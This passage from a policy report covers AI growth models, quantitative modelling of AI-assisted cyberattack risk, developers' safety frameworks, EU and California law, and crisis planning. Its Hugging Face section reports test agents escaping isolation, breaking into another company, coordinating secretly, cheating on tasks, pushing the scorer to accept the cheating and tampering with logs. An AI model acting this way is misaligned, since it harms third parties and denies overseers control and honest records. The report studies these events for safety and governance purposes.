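The other objection is that some tasks will stay hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical tasks could keep human labour necessary even when computing power is plentiful. In 2026 AI proved major mathematical results, while Jones and Tonetti still count rewiring a renovated building among the jobs likely to need people for decades. This contrast is hard to fit into Korinek and Suh's model or GATE, which both rank all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a different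 obstacle. If AI does 99% of the work but people still have to check it, the checking limits growth. This limit will not apply to mathematical proofs, which computers can check, but it may well apply to medicine or law.

Potlogea and Ho reply that they built several of the sceptics' objections into GATE and still got very fast growth. They add that critics also fault GATE for leaving out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster still. Their results with the added obstacles answer the claim that job-switching costs or cautious investors would prevent a boom, but not the point about adoption. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE leaves out the gradual spread of technology through the economy, and they define full automation as the point at which AI can do every task, even if people still do some of them. A hospital may take years to use an AI system that could already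 do part of its work. Until a model includes that delay, its dates for faster growth will probably be too early, even if it is right about what eventually happens.

### Politics, accidents and institutions

Equations are useful for checking written scenarios. Plan A, for example, describes a 200-fold rise in average wealth during the 2030s, which would require growth of about 70% a year. Korinek and Suh's figure of 18% a year would multiply output only about fivefold in a decade. This does not prove Plan A's figure wrong, but its supporters need to explain which assumptions account for the gap.

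A computed scenario can also be consistent because it leaves out most of what could go wrong. In *GATE*, a single benevolent planner makes all the investment decisions, so companies do not compete and the United States and China do not race. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone can always find work at some wage, so there is no unemployment. Choices by companies and governments explain why job losses differ between two of the British scenarios. Korinek and Suh's model can include such choices only as a limit on which tasks machines may do, and the user must set that limit.

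Omitting accidents from a growth model matters most when a government uses the model to judge a safety rule. GATE's users can cap the size of AI training runs and see how much the cap reduces growth. But the model leaves out theft and loss of control of AI systems, so it shows the lost growth without any harm the cap might prevent. Some growth models do include danger. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Charles Jones on the trade-off between growth and existential risk, and by Acemoglu and Lensman on why a society might do best to adopt a technology gradually when its harms are uncertain.

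Weak links may also make the harms come sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking one link, such as the financial system. If so, a government may have to pay for stronger defences well before AI makes the country much richer.

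## Putting numbers on a threat model of AI-assisted cyberattack

How much a government should spend on defences against AI-assisted attacks depends partly on how much damage it expects the attacks to cause. A threat model shows where a safeguard could interrupt an attack, but not whether the safeguard is worth £1 million or £100 million. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and its collaborators published three papers on how to work this out.

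*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building maps the paths by which a hazard, such as an AI model's ability to find software flaws, could lead to harm. Risk estimation gives each path a likelihood and a size of harm. The paper uses "scenario" for a single path, so its scenarios resemble the hospital threat model more than the British government's accounts of whole futures.

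They argue that scenarios and estimates are both needed. Without estimates, people can't weigh a small, frequent loss against a rare disaster or decide which safeguard to pay for. But people who make estimates without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easiest, which for AI is usually a model's test score, even though the harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how well the victims have protected themselves.

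### Fault trees and event trees

The method comes largely from nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Engineers could not count past catastrophes, so they broke the failure down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined them. Critics attacked the figures, and the Commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study also found that minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year began with minor faults.

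A fault tree starts with the outcome to be prevented and works backwards through its causes. It joins causes with AND if all of them must happen, and with OR if any one is enough. Suppose an attack on a hospital causes a major loss only if the attackers get in, spread to clinical systems and leave the hospital without working backups. In this example, with invented figures, they have two independent ways in, which work 30% and 20% of the time, so at least one works 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). If attackers who get in spread to clinical systems 30% of the time, and the backups then fail 30% of the time, the chance of a major loss is about 4% (0.44 × 0.3 × 0.3). If AI raises the chance of spreading to 45% and changes nothing else, the chance of a major loss rises to about 6%.

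An event tree runs forwards from one event, here the break-in, and branches wherever a defence could hold or fail. With the original figures, 70% of break-ins go no further, 21% spread but staff restore the systems, and 9% end in a major loss. Engineers often use event trees and fault trees together, because a fault tree helps them find the combinations of failures that cause the worst outcome, while an event tree also shows the milder ones.

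Once regulators have estimates like these, they can limit the risk itself. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). AI developers' capability thresholds instead depend on what a model can do.

Touzet and colleagues found that risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines combines estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the most unacceptable events. They want the same for AI. They also call for research into provably safe AI, because developers can hardly give such guarantees for systems whose inner workings they cannot fully explain.

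### From £20 million to £54 million

An invented example shows how the estimates combine. Without AI, criminals make 50 serious attempts a year on a country's hospitals, 4% of them succeed, and each success costs £10 million. AI then increases all three factors.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 50 | 75 | 1.5 times |
| Share that succeed | 4% | 6% | 1.5 times |
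| Loss per success | £10 million | £12 million | 1.2 times |
| Expected loss a year | £20 million | £54 million | 2.7 times |

None of the three factors even doubles, but the increases multiply, so the expected loss almost triples.

The government can use the same calculation to compare safeguards. Better monitoring by AI developers might bring the success rate back to 4%, and better backups might cut the loss per success to £8 million. Either measure alone would reduce the expected loss from £54 million to £36 million, so the cheaper one is better value. Both together would reduce it to £24 million. The combined saving of £30 million is less than the sum of the two separate savings, £36 million, because backups save nothing on attacks that monitoring has already prevented.

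Each of these factors is uncertain, and multiplying them makes the result more uncertain still. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that each figure in the "with AI" column lies between half and twice the best guess, so that the success rate, for example, could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a random value for each factor, with values near the best guess more likely, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times. If the factors vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution, in which halving is as likely as doubling, 90% of the resulting loss estimates fall between about £16 million and £180 million. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, compared with four times for each factor. About 9% of the estimates are below £20 million, the expected loss without AI.

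The average total is about £70 million, above the middle value of £54 million, because the high totals are much further from the middle than the low ones. The range would be wider if the factors rose and fell together, as they might if AI turned out to be more useful to criminals in general than the expert thought. If they always moved together, the range would run from about £7 million to £430 million.

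### Nine kinds of attack

The third paper applies the method to real types of crime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, and kept nine combinations, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They favoured attacks that had been common and that they expected AI to make worse. They measured all harm in dollars, which makes the results easy to add up but leaves out deaths and injuries.

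Each of the nine models multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate the chance of success, the models split an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups what attackers do under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. The models include a stage only if failing at it would stop the whole attack, and they treat each stage as either succeeding or failing, with no partial success.

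The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using incident reports and industry surveys, and had a cybersecurity expert review each of their nine models. In one model, criminals steal and lock a small company's data and demand a ransom. The researchers estimated that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per successful attack, which comes to $102 million a year. To test whether reviewers would approve whatever they were shown, the researchers gave one of them 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person.

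### What the experts had to answer

To estimate AI's effect, the researchers needed a link between what AI can do in tests and what criminals could do with it. They used two benchmarks and ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. In general terms, the researchers asked experts how likely criminals would be to succeed at a given stage of an attack if they had full use of an AI model that could reliably solve a given task but none harder.

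The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model had ten factors, each with five levels of AI ability, so every expert made 50 estimates. For each, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

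One threat model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so the nine people covered only the ransomware attack on small companies. For the other eight threat models, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts. They also ran the simulation on the ransomware model to compare its estimates with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

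The researchers then joined the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The arrows lead from the benchmark scores through the four factors to the yearly loss, so a user can enter a new AI model's scores and get a new estimate. The researchers used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through the network. Each run took all its values from one expert, so if an expert was pessimistic about several factors, those pessimistic estimates were used together.

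### Wide ranges

The paper gives the full ranges that the simulated experts estimated for the ransomware attack on small companies. Each cell in the table below shows the most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that has mastered both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group a year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
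| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Total loss a year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

With late-2025 AI, the top of the range for the total loss is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely total is not comparable to the almost identical $102 million estimated without AI, because that earlier figure came from multiplying best guesses together, not from a simulation. The human experts expected AI to increase the total far more than the simulated experts did, sometimes over ten times as much.

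The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the other two, which cover espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead or slow down attackers who were already skilled. But part of the fall probably came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the hospital example, an expert who kept the best guess of £54 million but ignored the chance of very high losses would cut the average from £70 million to £54 million.

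The researchers also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change, using logarithms because the factors multiply. In the hospital example, the number of attempts and the success rate would each account for 41% of the increase, and the loss per success for 18%. The largest contributor varied across the nine real models, so defenders can't rely on one remedy for every kind of attack. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

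Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but think the figures can help people compare risks and set priorities. Even comparisons between attacks need caution, because eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts whose tendencies can turn an increase into a decrease.

### Are the experts only guessing?

The estimates are largely guesses, and some experts guessed carelessly. One gave a figure three times lower than the estimate without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one factor. Experts should have been less sure of answers that were far from the group's average. Some were, but for others, uncertainty was almost unrelated to distance from the average (the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8).

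The best reply is that putting numbers on a threat model at least shows where the experts' guesses differ. In the workshop, the experts disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, which researchers can test. If they had only called the risk "significant", nobody would have known about this disagreement.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge, however, that splitting a question into small parts has drawbacks. An expert who answers a broad question can allow for attack routes that the diagrams leave out, and experts who answer narrow questions may each picture a different attack. Researchers could check for these problems by also asking experts directly for the total yearly loss. If the experts' answer were far from the model's estimate, at least one of the two would be wrong.

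The estimates can also be wrong if the modeller treats related events as independent. Suppose half of the hospital's attackers are skilled and have a 50% chance of beating each of the last two defences, while the rest have a 10% chance. Each defence then fails 30% of the time on average, so if the failures were independent, both would fail 9% of the time. They actually both fail 13% of the time, because an attacker who beats one defence is more likely to be skilled and therefore to beat the other. This makes the chance of a major loss 5.7% instead of 4%, an error almost as large as AI's whole effect on the success rate in the example.

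Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each stage given that the one before it succeeded. They still treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the success rate, although easier success would surely attract more criminals. Such links are hard to add because even ten factors form 45 pairs. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, which modellers can rarely justify.

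Only real events can show whether the totals are roughly right. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and no rise appears, its makers have to find out why. This check is becoming harder as more criminals use AI, because nobody can observe what they would have achieved without it. Reports of the damage from attacks also vary widely between sources. Controlled trials, in which people attempt the same tasks with and without AI, would avoid both problems, though no one can run a realistic trial with a state's best spies.

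### Benchmarks and real attacks

A benchmark can show that an AI model has an ability, but not how often criminals will use it or how much damage they will do. Experts at the workshop broadly agreed that benchmarks need to fit the particular attack. In the ransomware model, ransom size depends on the Cybench score, though the researchers concede that the two are probably only weakly related. They found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, a large part of many attacks.

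Even results from a suitable benchmark are hard to turn into a single level of ability. On BountyBench, the best AI system the researchers knew of had found five of the 47 flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. To place the system on their scale, they added up those ranks and treated it as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the others. This credited it with 12 flaws it had missed and ignored the three hardest it had found.

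The scores also went out of date quickly. The study assumed that the best AI of late 2025 could solve about half of Cybench, but by the end of that year the top score was 82%. The right-hand column of the table is probably now the better guide to what criminals could do with the best models if they had full use of them.

Better evidence, such as trials in which AI systems attack realistic practice networks, could replace these benchmarks. The threat model's structure would stay the same, but experts would have to estimate the effect of each new measure, so replacing a benchmark takes weeks of their time.

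A more serious weakness is that the nine models hold defences constant while attackers improve. Hospitals and companies can also use AI to repair their software, and AI developers can make their models harder to misuse. The researchers left out both because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster and think determined criminals can currently get past most safeguards. They could add each as another factor. If developers' safeguards stopped attackers from using AI in two thirds of attempts, for example, much of the increase from £20 million to £54 million would disappear. But an ordinary Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so it can't show attackers adapting to better defences and defenders then responding. People can play out those reactions in a tabletop exercise.

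### Harms that nobody has listed

The total covers only the attacks that the researchers thought of and chose to model, which amounts to giving every other attack a probability of zero. The method also gives a risk of zero for attacks that are possible only with AI, because it estimates how much AI multiplies an existing risk, and these attacks have no existing risk to multiply.

The choice of nine attacks makes such gaps more likely, because it favours attacks that were already common. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers one omission, programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. Experts had also warned the SaferAI team about attacks by AI agents acting on their own. Murray and colleagues considered it reasonable to leave out such new kinds of attack, because they would probably be a small part of the risk over the following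 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. All nine models have a human attacker, so none of them could have been used to estimate the risk of such an incident, though one incident doesn't prove that the omitted attacks were a large share of the risk.

The standard way to account for unlisted causes in a fault tree is a leak term, an extra probability that the harm happens in some way the tree doesn't show. The SaferAI team set it to zero for simplicity. In the hospital example, a 1% chance each year of an unlisted attack costing £5 billion would add £50 million to the expected loss and nearly double it. The government couldn't determine from records of past attacks whether 1% is more accurate than 0.1% or 5%, but stating a figure at least lets others challenge it.

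This objection most weakens claims that a risk is acceptably low. A government that reads £54 million as the most it is likely to lose could be badly wrong, but it can still use the model to compare two ways of stopping an attack the model includes. For attacks outside the model, it has to give extra weight to safeguards that work however the attackers get in, such as the hospital backups that did well in the stress test against the British scenarios.

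## Threat models in developers' safety frameworks and in law

Even a good estimate of the damage from AI-assisted attacks does not oblige anyone to prevent it. Leading AI developers try to connect threat models to action through safety frameworks, in which they name the severe harms they fear and set capability thresholds for them. Each threshold is part of an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, then the developer must apply specified protections to it. Developers can make these commitments without agreeing on when a model will reach the threshold, which is their main advantage.

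### From a feared weapon to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the whole sequence for a chemical or biological weapon made with an AI system's help.

| Stage | What Anthropic has settled on |
|---|---|
| Feared harm | An individual or small group causes a catastrophe with a known type of weapon |
| Ability the AI would need | Giving significant help to someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree |
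| Threshold | A model has that ability, which Anthropic labels CB-1 |
| Test | Quick tests of biological knowledge, backed by slower studies |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security against theft |

The test is the weakest stage. Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote the policy in February that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had switched on the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

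The next threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, puts that model above CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic therefore kept its existing biological safeguards. Both decisions depended on judgement, although the threshold defined what to look for.

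### Which threats have a threshold

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). The table shows which threats have a threshold in each company's framework.

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
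| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | No, but under study | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |

Companies with much the same evidence have included different risks in their safety frameworks. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into its other policies (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*), while Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. This may be partly because OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

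The gap in Anthropic's column is surprising because Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills at length and blocks many requests for help with hacking. It judged Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.1, its strongest models yet at cybersecurity, and chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters. But Anthropic hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have made it hold the models back.

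The companies also differ in how much of the path to harm they describe publicly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, spends about two pages on how a misaligned AI system could cause a catastrophe, then about 40 on why this is unlikely. The argument has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities and that "threat modeling is sufficient". The claim about threat modeling gets about two pages. If Anthropic has overlooked a path, most of the other claims offer little protection, because they concern the paths it considered.

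Developers have good reason to publish less about weapons, since detailed steps would help the people they want to stop. Anthropic allows itself to redact such material but must disclose that it has done so. An outside reviewer who sees the full text can partly make up for the loss of public detail. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent critique, Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

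### When a model reaches the threshold

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows what can happen when a company has defined which abilities require a response but not what the response will be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

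By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The threshold worked well as a warning, because OpenAI told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion and then strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI had not planned its response well enough in advance, and had to decide in a few weeks what it could have decided the year before.

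Anthropic had set out how it would respond to automated AI research but struggled to decide whether it had reached the threshold. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms each normally give a threefold improvement in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling the pace would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

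In August, Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR had seen the private version of the report, whose figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

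On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It now has to get outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It also plans to record all critical AI development work, search those records for dangerous behaviour by people or AI systems, and research much stronger security, but none of these measures requires it to stop.

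### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it intends to follow whatever other developers do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others do not.

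Anthropic now commits to delays in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It may pause in other circumstances but doesn't have to.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And some of the safeguards needed at higher levels may be impossible for one company. For example, RAND considers security against the most capable states not currently achievable. Anthropic chose not to make its future requirements easy to meet because it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful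 would set the pace of development.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily have thought the promise was firmer.

The change attracted strong criticism. In November, the Center for AI Safety led a statement accusing Anthropic of taking severe risks, as described in the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, and appeared the day before Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organisers also cited the February decision.

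Anthropic is right that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. Its solution is to make its commitments depend on what competitors do, but this works badly if every company does it, because one careless company can then release all the others from their commitments. OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting development in eight of 12 companies' policies, but one of the eight is Anthropic's, whose conditions are now narrow.

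On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the six-week delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. This shows that a company can delay a release without a binding rule. However, the purpose was to strengthen protection against unauthorised hacking, a threat for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Outsiders therefore could not have used the policy to predict the delay, and they cannot use it to judge when the delay should end.

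In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive now calls for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside AI companies (Amodei, 2026). He also wants laws to slow AI's improvement of itself, but he rejects a halt to AI development.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess those models' risks. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties, and its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole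 Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety and security chapter, a developer has to work through these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the developer must look for others.
2. Write scenarios for each risk, in suitable number and detail.
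3. Model the risk with state-of-the-art methods, building on those scenarios.
4. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, in numbers or in words.
5. Compare the result with risk tiers that the developer has set in advance, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

The scenarios in the Code are paths to a particular harm, like the hospital threat model, and the middle steps match what the SaferAI team calls risk modelling. The chapter also covers risks missing from the companies' own lists. Anthropic, for example, has to analyse cyberattacks and manipulation even though its policy sets no threshold for either. The company addresses such legal duties in a separate document.

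Developers send their full analysis to the EU's AI Office, but the public sees summaries at most. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the European Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will use these powers. Because developers choose their own tiers and decide what risk is acceptable, the Commission will probably find it easier to penalise them for omitting an analysis than for taking the risks too lightly in one.

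California requires less. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law does not require written scenarios or risk modelling. Its threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less in it.

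### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities, as it later explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

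OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents in supposedly isolated environments that communicated through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

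In OpenAI's early account, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated, the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the test was scored. This matters for a threat model because a developer can lock solutions away, but agents that want to know how they are judged may attack any system that might contain that information.

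Existing frameworks covered parts of this chain:

| What happened | What the frameworks contained |
|---|---|
| Agents found and exploited security flaws | OpenAI had a threshold for hacking ability |
| Agents got round the controls on them | OpenAI was studying the undermining of safeguards but had set no threshold; Anthropic had one for misaligned AI, aimed at sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier |
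| About 1,200 agents shared what they learned | Anthropic's policy does not mention agents coordinating, and the research areas that OpenAI named in 2025 do not include it |
| Agents broke into another company | The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm |

An appendix to the EU Code already listed "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published a threshold for AI systems working together against their developers. Evaluating agents one at a time could also have missed this danger, because agents that share discoveries can achieve things that none of them would alone.

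Timing was also a problem, because under an if-then commitment a developer normally adds safeguards after testing a model and comparing the result with a threshold. In July the danger arose during the test, when OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Developers therefore need strong isolation and monitoring before they know whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic, which had reported similar escapes by its own agents, responded by raising its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI promised more secure research systems and wider monitoring of its models' reasoning. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without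 safeguards*, 2026). If courts accept that argument, a developer could be liable for harm from dangers it should have included in its threat models.

### Do thresholds remove the need to forecast?

Thresholds have an advantage over plans that depend on dates. Someone who expects dangerous hacking ability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2035 can agree today on what should happen when a model has it. In the case of Astra, for example, OpenAI's response did not depend on anyone having predicted the date, August 2026.

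But safeguards take time to build, so a developer has to forecast when it will need them. Suppose a threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours and the safeguards take six months to prepare. If horizons double every seven months, the developer can start preparing them when horizons reach about 55 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, it has to start at about 32 hours. A developer that expects the slower pace and gets the faster one will reach the threshold about three months after starting, with the safeguards half ready.

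The newer rules partly reflect this. Anthropic's threshold for automated research allows the company to act on what it expects, and it did so in November. It had admitted to investors that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. The EU Code requires developers to estimate when they will reach their next risk tier and to explain their assumptions. Both approaches need a forecast of one developer's progress over the next year or so, which is easier to make and check than a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Outsiders still can't check Anthropic's forecasts properly, because some of them remain secret.

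Thresholds, like the numerical risk estimates, cover only harms that someone has listed, so better forecasts would not have helped with the gap that the July incident exposed. Developers can now add agent coordination to their lists, but the next unexpected harm may be a different one. They can also adopt safeguards that don't depend on predicting a particular harm, such as isolating agents, keeping tamper-proof logs and limiting what each agent can access.

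As another remedy, OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The training itself would trigger the requirement, so developers would have to argue for safety even if no test had shown a listed ability. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that this is still a distant goal for AI. The writers of a safety case would also have to show that they had considered enough ways for things to go wrong, a claim that Anthropic defended in two pages.

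## Planning government capabilities across 32 AI crises

When a developer's safeguards fail, a government may have to deal with the consequences. To prepare for emergencies, officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then plan for those at the top. In capability-based planning, they instead take a wide range of crises, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, and give priority to the capabilities that help in many of them. A "capability" here is something a government can do, such as cutting a data centre off from the internet, not an ability of an AI model.

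Defence and homeland security planners already use capability-based planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) pilots the method for AI. The paper argues that AI is too unpredictable for planners to rank crises by likelihood, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can appear abruptly. It cites the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of what can go wrong when a government prepares for one specific scenario.

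### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, it was also the only disease for which officials had a pandemic-scale worst-case scenario. The 2019 version of that scenario had 820,000 deaths in the UK. Officials based a separate scenario for new infectious diseases on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, and its 2019 version had 200 deaths. They had no scenario for a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza.

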